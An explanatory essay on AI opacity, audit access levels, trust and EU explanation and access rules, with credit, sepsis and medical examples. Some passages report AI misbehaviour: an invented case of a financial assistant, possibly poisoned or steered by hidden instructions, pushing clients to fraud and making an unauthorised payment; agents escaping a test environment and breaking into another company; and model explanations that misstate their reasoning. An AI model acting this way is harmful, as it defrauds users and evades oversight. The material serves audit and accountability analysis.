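# When to open the black box of an AI system, and what to inspect inside

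## What a black box is and what can be opened

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. For example, a loan applicant may receive a refusal, or a doctor a diagnosis, without being able to follow how the system produced it. The term applies mainly to machine learning, where developers choose a general design, a training procedure and a set of examples, and the procedure then finds the numbers that turn inputs into outputs. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the difficulty to the fact that developers do not choose these numbers themselves and so may not know what each one contributes.

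AI systems vary widely in size and in what they produce. A credit scorer estimates an applicant's risk of default from their income, debts and repayment history, and a bank employee uses the estimate to accept or refuse the loan. A hospital sepsis alarm uses vital signs and laboratory results from a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the estimate passes a threshold. A frontier language model, one of the most capable of its day, takes in text and produces text; once developers connect it to tools, it can also search files, run code or make payments. The scorer and the alarm each return one number per case, while the language model can produce pages of text and a series of actions, any of which someone may later have to account for.

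### Closed to whom, and why

Whether a system is a black box depends on who is trying to understand it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition Zednik adopts, calls a system opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output, and they differ from one person to the next. For example, the teller who enters data into a loan-risk system needs to know what each field means and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system needs to know the internal variables that link input to output. An examiner has to check that it complies with privacy and anti-discrimination law, and a rejected applicant needs to understand why they were refused. A printout of the system's internal numbers would help the engineer a little but would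 be almost no use to the others.

Systems are also closed for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's 2016 list, now standard, has three: deliberate concealment, the viewer's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between the mathematics of the model and the way people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates them for medicine.

Developers can choose to conceal some parts of an AI system and leave others open. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* distinguishes the learning algorithm, the training data and the finished model, and notes that developers often hide the model or the data because the algorithm is already public. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine the two usual defences of such secrecy, which are that disclosure would give away trade secrets and that applicants would use it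 to game the system. These worries can be genuine, but they can also shield a decision-maker who has cut corners, so Cofone and Strandburg would not let the decision-maker choose what to disclose.

Lack of expertise is easier to remedy, in principle, because a court or a patient can call in an expert. Size is a problem even for experts. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who can understand how a machine works but cannot examine all of it because it has too many connections. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), current language models have hundreds of billions or trillions of internal numbers, and full access to them may still not reveal what caused a particular output.

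A developer who publishes a model's weights (its internal numbers) removes only some of the concealment, because the training data can stay hidden. The refused applicant still cannot read the weights, and even an expert who can read them cannot follow them. More disclosure does not always help a regulator either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices overwhelm the capacity to review them.

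The owner of a model can disclose information about it even when no one understands its computation. Cofone and Strandburg point out that the owner can describe the training data and the main design choices, and report how often the system errs and for which groups of people.

Humphreys's definition also refers to a time, which matters when a hospital's AI system is updated. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients alike in every relevant respect, but gets a different diagnosis for the second because the supplier updated the model between the consultations. The doctor may have understood the old version well enough to work with it, but cannot tell how or why the update changed the system's behaviour. Hatherley calls this "update opacity". The same problem can arise across two hospitals that update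 their copies separately on local data.

### One prediction, step by step

A credit scorer small enough to work by hand contains most of what an inspector might look at inside a neural network. The figures here are invented. The input is three numbers from 0 to 1: income 0.4, debt 0.7, and missed payments 1.0. The network has two internal units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise.

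- Unit A has weights −1, 2 and 0.5. Its sum is −0.4 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it passes on 1.5.
- Unit B has weights 2, −1 and −1. Its sum is 0.8 − 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.9, so it passes on 0.
- The output step multiplies A's result by 1.2 and B's by −0.8, then subtracts 1.0. That gives 0.8, the raw score or logit. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.8), converts it to 0.69, a 69% estimated risk of default.

The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every applicant. Engineers call the constant −1.0 a bias and usually count it among the weights. The activations are the 1.5 and the 0, which the network computes for each applicant. An applicant with the same debt, an income of 1.0 and no missed payments produces activations of 0.4 and 1.3 and a risk of about 17%. Anyone who has the weights can recompute the activations for any input that was saved.

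A gradient measures how much a result would change if one number changed slightly. For the first applicant, a small increase in debt raises the raw score by 2.4 times that increase, while a small increase in missed payments raises it by 0.6 times that increase. Inspectors can use these gradients to see which inputs an output is sensitive to. Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights. It repeatedly compares outputs with known outcomes and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples.

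Anyone can follow nine numbers, but even in this small network the units came without labels. Unit A responds to high debt and low income. A reader might call it "overstretched", but that label is the reader's interpretation of three weights. Large networks are much harder to interpret this way. Zednik notes that deep networks often learn abstract properties of their environment that do not map neatly onto individual weights, so someone could read every weight and still miss what the network had learned.

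A language model has many layers that each do the same kind of arithmetic. Software cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. The layers transform those lists, producing intermediate values called activations, and the last step gives a score to every token that might come next. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. It is the easiest intermediate material to read, but the model produces it token by token like any other text, so it isn't a transcript of the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work which found that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

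### The system around the model

Few people use a model on its own. Between the user and the weights there may be filters on inputs and outputs, a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text), a store of documents that the software searches, and a set of tools. If an assistant refuses a request, the user cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. Casper and colleagues count this inability to study components separately among the main limits of outside testing. Simpler systems also depend on the software around them. Hatherley describes a diagnostic model that falters because a hospital's new record-keeping software supplies data in a different format. If the same thing happened to a sepsis alarm, an inspector who looked only at the weights would find no change.

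*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence an investigator might want after something goes wrong. Some of it comes from building the model: training and fine-tuning data, training settings and logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Some comes from deployment, such as the prompts in force, the document store, the record of each tool call, and the rules that route requests between components. The rest, activations and the exact text assembled for the model at a given moment, exists only briefly while the system runs. Operators rarely save it, so an investigator who arrives a month later may find that the evidence closest to the event is gone.

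Their paper uses one invented incident throughout. A financial firm deploys a language-model assistant that can execute transactions. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store, hostile instructions hidden in a text the assistant read, a model update, or a weak check on the payment tool. The firm can search its logs and replay events but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test the fine-tuning data. A regulator with neither kind of access sees only the harmful outputs and must infer the cause from them, with much less confidence.

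### Four kinds of access

Auditors describe their access to an AI system with terms borrowed from software testing. Casper and colleagues use black-, grey- and white-box access, and add "outside-the-box" access for everything that surrounds the model.

| Access | What the inspector has | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, nothing else | Submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores |
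| Grey-box | Also some intermediate information: output probabilities, reasoning text or selected activations | Read off how close a language model came to a different answer, without sampling it hundreds of times |
| White-box | Can read and run weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune | Use gradients to search for a small change in the readings that silences a sepsis alarm; fine-tune a language model to see whether a suppressed ability returns |
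| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results, staff | Discover that the alarm's training data came from a hospital with a very different mix of patients |

Outside-the-box access and white-box access provide different information, and neither includes the other. An inspector who has every document but cannot query the model cannot test it, and one who has only the weights may never learn what data the model was trained on. Developers can also grant white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto" version in which the auditor runs any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

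The meanings of these labels vary between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies reasoning text as black-box access and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, without any model internals. Most of that material is outside-the-box in the table above. Readers therefore learn little from an audit report's claim of "grey-box access" unless the report lists what the auditors could access.

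Other terms of access matter besides depth, including how much time evaluators get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes theirs as the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

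### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

People use the words "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 people from industry and academia, and 10 of them associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of the particular output. The literature it reviewed sometimes treated interpretability and explainability as the same and sometimes as different.

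Transparency means that information about a system is available to someone who can use it. What they need depends on what they are entitled to do. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) takes this point from the legal scholar Kaminski: a person with a right to correct mistakes has to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination has to see the factors used. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model computes its output, and the word also names research into this. *Transparent AI* (2025) distinguishes interpretability, which concerns how the model functions internally, from explanation, which concerns why it made a particular decision. An explanation is therefore an account of one output, and it may be false.

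Interpretability, transparency and explanation do not always occur together. A bank can score loans with a one-page points table but keep the table secret, so the model is interpretable but not transparent to applicants. A company can release a language model's weights, code and data even though no one can say how the model arrives at an answer. A refused applicant can receive a fluent letter that gives "short credit history" as the reason when the score actually depended on a postcode. *Transparency as Answerability* argues that an explanation must be true of the underlying process, because a false one gives the applicant nothing sound to contest.

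### Does it work, why this output, who answers

Much of the argument over black boxes confuses separate questions. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alarm stays silent and a patient deteriorates. The hospital can find out whether the alarm works in general by comparing alerts with outcomes across many patients, without understanding the model. Hatherley observes, however, that a comparison between doctors and a system can come out differently for the whole population, the local community or a protected group. Why the alarm stayed silent for this patient is a different question, about one computation and the data that fed it, and a system with an excellent overall record can still have failed here for a bad reason.

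It is possible to learn how a system behaves overall without learning why it made a particular decision, and vice versa. Cofone and Strandburg recount that Amazon discovered by testing that its CV-screening model disadvantaged women. Such a test can be reason enough to abandon a tool, even if it doesn't explain why any one applicant was rejected. An engineer, meanwhile, might work out exactly why one alarm stayed silent and learn nothing about how often that happens.

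We cannot settle who is responsible for the result by inspecting the weights, because responsibility is a question about people and institutions. In the case of the fraudulent financial assistant, the provider might establish that poisoned fine-tuning data caused the behaviour. We would still need to decide whether the provider should have screened the data, whether the firm should have let the assistant execute transactions at all, and which of them owes the clients their money.

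## Whether trust requires seeing inside

A hospital can count how often its sepsis alarm is right. Researchers disagree over whether that count is enough to justify relying on an alarm whose workings nobody can follow. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collects statements of the common view that it is not enough. One comes from NIST, the US standards agency, which holds that explainability is necessary to determine whether an AI system is trustworthy. Others think a good record is enough, and point out that we already rely on many things we cannot explain.

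The dispute is about warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how well a system performs. People can trust a system too much or too little, and Shen gives an example of each. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia manually steered off the computer's route and hit a reef.

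### The comparison with medicines

The best-known defence of opaque systems comes from medical ethics. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients improved justified prescribing both drugs. The argument is that doctors may use a diagnostic model on the same kind of evidence, provided someone has tested it as carefully as a drug.

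Defenders add that explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because theory held that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that this was false. So a plausible account of why a treatment should work is weaker evidence than a trial showing that it does.

I think the comparison with drugs holds, but the limits of drug evidence apply to AI models too. A trial supports using a drug for particular patients with a particular condition, and it measures how those patients fare. A model that has only matched the labels on stored scans has not passed an equivalent test. A supplier can also change a model between two consultations, as in Hatherley's example of update opacity, whereas a drug's composition stays the same.

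A test can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals were sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. People who favour transparent models cite this case because anyone who can read such a model can see the weight on asthma and correct it. Defenders of opaque models reply, correctly, that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. But someone still has to notice the problem. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because those patients received the same care. An inspector could have found it without opening the network, by comparing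 its predictions for patient records that differed only in asthma, but only if they had thought to check the effect of asthma.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain the process. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bird-watchers who both identify a bird correctly, the novice by guessing and the expert by recognising it. Only the expert's belief is justified, although the expert could not describe the mental steps that led to it.

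Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI under the name "computational reliabilism". They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing a dose if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time, and four kinds of evidence bear on whether it does:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
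- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
- Track record: they look at where earlier implementations succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the system and its results.

Durán had drawn up this list with another co-author, Formanek, for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma accept that it needs adjusting for medicine.

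They object that transparency leads to a regress. Suppose one program makes a diagnosis from a scan, and a second program explains the diagnosis by highlighting the parts of the scan that influenced it. The doctor now needs to know whether the second program is right about the first. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem again.

This is a good reason not to believe an explanation just because it looks convincing. However, the regress doesn't arise for a model that people can read directly, the kind Cynthia Rudin recommends in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A reliabilist should also accept that an explanation program can earn trust through a record of correct results, as any other opaque tool does. Durán and Jongsma end up closer to this view than their opening suggests. They first argue that reliability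 does not require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. They leave open how the two should combine.

### Trust as a prediction about behaviour

Shen makes the stronger claim that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the black box is both. His argument starts from a definition. Trusting a system means trusting it to do something in particular, which he calls a contract. The contract specifies the cases the system will face, the measurements of its behaviour on them, and what counts as success. For a sepsis alarm, the cases might be next year's patients at one hospital, and success might mean catching a minimum share of sepsis cases without exceeding a maximum number of false alarms. The system's trustworthiness is then a probability:

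P(S = 1 | B)

Here S = 1 means the system meets the contract, and B is all the available evidence about its behaviour, which can include test results, proofs about the model's design, and anything learned from its internals.

The next premise is that an AI system computes a fixed function: given the same input and the same random seed (the number that fixes its chance choices), it returns the same output. Someone who can run the system at will on any data can therefore measure whatever behaviour the contract mentions, so running it is enough to check that behaviour. Looking inside isn't necessary, because it is another way to gather evidence about the same behaviour, and for complicated systems it isn't enough on its own. Shen compares this with software engineering, where programmers test large programs as well as reading them.

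This argument has some gaps. A hospital that can run the alarm a million times still has no records of next year's patients. Shen recognises this and distinguishes estimating performance on the contract's own data from the less certain task of inferring it from other data. He also requires people to state the contract in measurable terms. This is hard to do with ethical principles, and he answers that we should work harder at it.

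Shen also qualifies the claim that running a system is *necessary*, accepting that reading can be enough when the model and the contract are simple. For example, anyone who reads the nine numbers in the credit scorer described earlier can work out that more debt never lowers any applicant's estimated risk. Tests could confirm this only for the applicants tested.

Shen also thinks interpretability can help find faults. In one case he cites, an analysis showed that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. That finding alone suggests that the classifier will miss sauce without a spoon and report sauce where there is only a spoon. Inspecting a model's internals to establish that it will perform well is much harder, since internal steps that look sensible do not guarantee good results.

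His argument covers only trust in the system itself. He treats trust as a different and harder problem when another person or company uses the system on you, because you then also have to judge their motives. Loan applicants are always in this position, and they usually cannot run the scoring system.

### Reliable for whom, and where

How reliable a method is depends on the conditions in which it is used. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital that buys a system because it worked elsewhere assumes that its own patients and procedures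 are similar enough.

To check that assumption, the hospital needs to know who was in the training data, how people labelled the cases and where the system has failed before, none of which it can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Much of the evidence on Durán and Jongsma's list comes from developers and earlier users, so anyone who applies reliabilism seriously will need outside-the-box access, even if they never inspect the model's weights. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) similarly recommends adding "institutional explanations", which cover the company's design decisions, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the people who use the system.

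The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to photograph black holes. Its data are sparse and noisy, so many different images fit them. The analysis is also slow. A picture published in 2024, for example, used observations from 2018. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) argues that astronomers can establish that an opaque imaging method is reliable without opening it, but should trust it only where other methods independently check its results.

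They do find a harmful kind of opacity in the physical simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. This opacity limits what machine learning can contribute there, and making the learned method interpretable would not solve the problem.

### From believing an output to acting on it

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but deny that it justifies acting on the output when the consequences for someone are severe. One of their examples is COMPAS, a US tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. They argue that acting on such an estimate needs moral justification, which requires that the person can contest the decision and that someone is accountable for it. A reliable output provides neither. A prisoner has no way to get extenuating circumstances reflected in the score, and an accurate reoffending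 rate for 10,000 prisoners does not explain why this one would reoffend. They therefore want human procedures around the model, which they call a moral "wrapper".

I find this convincing for prison and credit decisions, but it isn't an argument for interpretability. Smart and colleagues say prisoners cannot contest the score because the model is opaque. But a one-page points table with no line for extenuating circumstances would ignore them just as completely. And a bank employee can correct a wrongly recorded missed payment and rerun the scorer even if it is opaque. Applicants need to know which information counted, which depends partly on legal duties to give reasons, and they need someone with the power to reconsider the decision.

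Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a prediction from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first, but they disagree about which risk to take, and inspecting the algorithm's internals cannot resolve that disagreement.

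Opacity matters more when a doctor and a system disagree about the diagnosis itself. Hatherley and colleagues take this "reconciliation problem" from a 2020 article by Krishnan, who also identifies two worries about clinicians who cannot understand a system's reasoning. They may not be justified in accepting its output, and they may be unable to tell whether bias has corrupted it. Evidence that the system is reliable helps a lot with the first worry, and comparing results across groups of patients helps with the second, but neither helps much when the doctor and the system disagree about one patient.

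Suppose a system gets a yes-or-no diagnosis right for 90% of patients and a doctor for 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the system will be right on 18 of those and the doctor on 8. If the doctor knows only the two accuracy rates, it is better to always defer to the system, even though those 8 patients will then be misdiagnosed. An explanation would be valuable if it helped the doctor tell those 8 patients from the other 18.

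### The standard for human experts

Some philosophers think that demanding to see inside an AI system applies a double standard. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumptions that medical AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Nobody can examine the neurons behind a radiologist's judgement. Hatherley and colleagues add that we rely on experts even though their explanations often do not match how they reached their conclusions.

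This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that doctors are transparent, but it doesn't show that people and machines should face the same tests. Shen points out that we can run a program repeatedly on an identical input, which we can hardly do with a person. Machines can therefore be tested more thoroughly than people, and it seems reasonable to expect their makers to do so. A human colleague, however, can answer questions about a case, consider a fact that the form left out, and be held responsible for a mistake.

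Durán and Jongsma argue that the doctor remains accountable for using the tool, just as doctors are accountable for using MRI scanners that they cannot fully explain. I think that works when the doctor has the time and knowledge to question the output, but less well when software acts before anyone has looked at its output.

### Feeling trust and catching errors

Surveys find that people prefer models they could understand. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked 320 people recruited online to read two short descriptions of decisions involving AI, one about a prison sentence and one about a meal plan. The descriptions varied in seven details, including whether someone who examined the model could understand its decision. On a four-point scale, participants rated the trustworthiness of processes with interpretable models at 2.4 and those with black boxes at 2.1. Information about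 how developers had trained and tested the model made slightly more difference, with ratings of 2.4 when it was available and 2.0 when it wasn't.

These ratings measure felt trust, since participants never used a system or saw one make a mistake. Participants also rated the interpretable processes as more consistent (2.8 against 2.4) and more technically competent (2.6 against 2.2). The descriptions didn't include how well any model performed, so participants seem to have treated interpretability as a sign of quality.

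Seeing inside a model can lead people to trust it too much. Shen cites experiments in which people gave a transparent model more autonomy than a black-box model, even when the transparent one performed worse, and were less able to correct its mistakes. He suggests that a model that appears understandable can give people false comfort. He also mentions older research on automation, in which knowing why a system had made an error increased people's trust in it even when that trust was unwarranted.

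Explanations that a separate method produces for a black-box model have had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with AI help. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system also highlighted the areas that had influenced its output. With the highlights, they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is the help a doctor needs when they disagree with it. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations made people and AI perform worse together, or made people more likely to accept the machine's answer without checking. In another experiment, people reported about as much trust when the explanations had no real content as when they were genuine.

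These experiments used different tasks and kinds of explanation, so I wouldn't draw a general conclusion about whether explanations help. A hospital considering an explanation tool should test it with its own doctors on cases where the right answer is known. It should count how often they accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones, because asking them whether they trust the system will not reveal this.

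### Which systems need more than a good record

Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it could stop a model from working well in new settings or worsen decisions by doctors and machines. This seems better than asking whether black boxes in general deserve trust, because the answer depends on how people use the system.

Relying on a tool's track record is easiest to justify when someone can check its results independently. An imaging method in astronomy can qualify, and so can a sepsis alarm if the hospital keeps comparing its alerts with what happens to patients and checks again after each update. In these cases, people can have good reason to believe the outputs without understanding the model.

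An AI system used for credit or sentencing decisions needs a good track record, but that is not enough, because the people affected need a way to contest the decision. The track record is also incomplete. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A scoring model that looks very accurate may therefore be wrong about the people refused, and inspecting the model would not supply the missing outcomes.

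Shen's argument fits general-purpose language models least well. Users give them tasks that nobody listed in advance, so there is often no clear contract to test. Outsiders usually cannot fix the random seed or run the model without limits, and the provider may replace the model. Looking inside might provide some of the missing evidence, depending on how well the inspection methods work. In the meantime, a firm can narrow what it relies on the model to do. For instance, it could let an assistant make payments only below a set amount and only to approved accounts, then test it on those payments.

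## What accountability requires: reasons, records and access to code

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs a person or company that owes them an answer. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first party may face consequences. What a lender must disclose about a loan decision therefore depends on who is asking. A refused applicant is looking for a mistake or a reason they can dispute. A court has to decide whether the lender broke a duty in one case, while a regulator wants to know whether the system meets the rules across thousands of cases. The public mostly needs figures on errors and complaints, and some reason to believe them.

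### What the affected person is owed

The leading European case is about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, the opposite of the assessment.

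The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice what this requires. The Vienna court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value.

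The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets a different test. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can tell which data it used and contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot refuse because its system is too complicated to explain.

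The ruling suggests that an explanation could be enough if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the bank using the invented credit scorer described earlier refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 50%. The first applicant, whose debt was 0.7, had an estimated risk of 69%. If their debt had been 0.36, the estimate would have been just under 50% and the bank would have accepted them. If they had the same debt but had never missed a payment, the estimate would have been 53% and the bank would still have refused them. An applicant who hears only that "missed payments" counted against them could spend years repairing their record and be refused again.

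The bank can produce these figures by changing the inputs and running the scorer again, without interpreting its weights. But many changes would reverse a decision, and the bank chooses which ones to mention. A bank whose scorer also used postcodes could tell the applicant about the debt but not the postcode.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also held that EU law does not allow Austria's general rule denying access wherever it would compromise a business secret.

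Sending the material to an authority also helps with another of the Vienna court's worries, that a company could give a false explanation without the recipient knowing. The expert had wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account. Where such a list contains other people's personal data, it has to go to the authority or court first. CK then receives reasons she can understand, and an official can compare them with material she may not see.

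These GDPR rights cover only decisions "based solely on automated processing". In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the same court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender that follows the score almost every time therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having an employee sign the refusal.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions in which a high-risk system played a part, even if an employee made the final choice. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment. Under the article, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the person can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already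 provide one. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much the right would add to the GDPR but concluded that it could still be useful. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The duty to describe the system's role may be the most useful part, because a bank would have to tell the applicant what its employee did with the score.

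### What authorities can demand, and from when

Regulators can obtain much more than applicants can. Under Article 74, as published by the European Commission, the national authorities that supervise high-risk systems get full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. They can get source code only on a reasoned request. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and the authority must have exhausted testing and checks based on the data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 74 does not mention model weights.

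The Commission's AI Office has wider powers over general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Article 92, also in the European Commission's text, allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified what access the Commission may request, including weights, source code, the infrastructure hosting the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' actions where needed to protect the evaluation.

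Articles 74, 86 and 92 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 74*). However, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

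The postponement weakens some powers that are formally in force. An authority can demand source code only to check it against technical requirements that do not yet bind anyone. It is entitled to see documentation, but the duties to write that documentation and keep logs are also postponed. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed too, so a deployer could dispute whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

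The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps using an older credit-scoring system without changing its design significantly might never owe an applicant an Article 86 explanation. For someone refused credit today, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

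| Provision | Who can ask | What they can get | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision | A plain account of the procedure and principles applied to their data | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force, but open to dispute until December 2027 |
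| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents and data sets, with source code as a last resort | Formally in force, but the requirements it serves to check are postponed |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office | Access to a general-purpose model, including its weights and code | In force |

### Why source code seldom settles a dispute

There is a good case for the last-resort rule in Article 74, although campaigners, who often demand source code, could see it as a concession to industry. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision-maker to account.

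Access to source code is insufficient partly because source code contains only what programmers write, which in a machine-learning system is mostly instructions for arithmetic. The small credit scorer's code would fit on a few lines. The same lines would run a scorer that ignored missed payments or one that refused anyone who had ever missed a payment, because the two would differ only in their weights.

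Conventional software is also hard to judge from its code. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can always determine from a program's code how it will behave, and experts regularly miss faults in code they review. A court also can't learn from the code what data the system received about a particular applicant, or whether the company was running that version when the decision was made.

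Kroll and colleagues say disclosure is unnecessary because a decision-maker can prove some important facts while keeping its program secret. One method works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, an agency runs its program, including the weights, through a hash function. The function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which the agency publishes. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

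If an applicant complains later, a judge can receive the program under seal, compute its string and compare it with the published one. If they match, the agency has not swapped the program. The judge can then run the applicant's recorded data through it and check whether it produces the same decision. If the program uses random numbers, as a visa lottery does, the agency must also fix their source in advance. Kroll and colleagues also describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the agency prove the committed program produced the result without showing the program even to the judge.

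These methods establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning the agency applied the same rule to everyone and did not invent it with a particular applicant in mind. They don't establish that the rule is fair, because an agency could commit to a discriminatory rule and apply it consistently.

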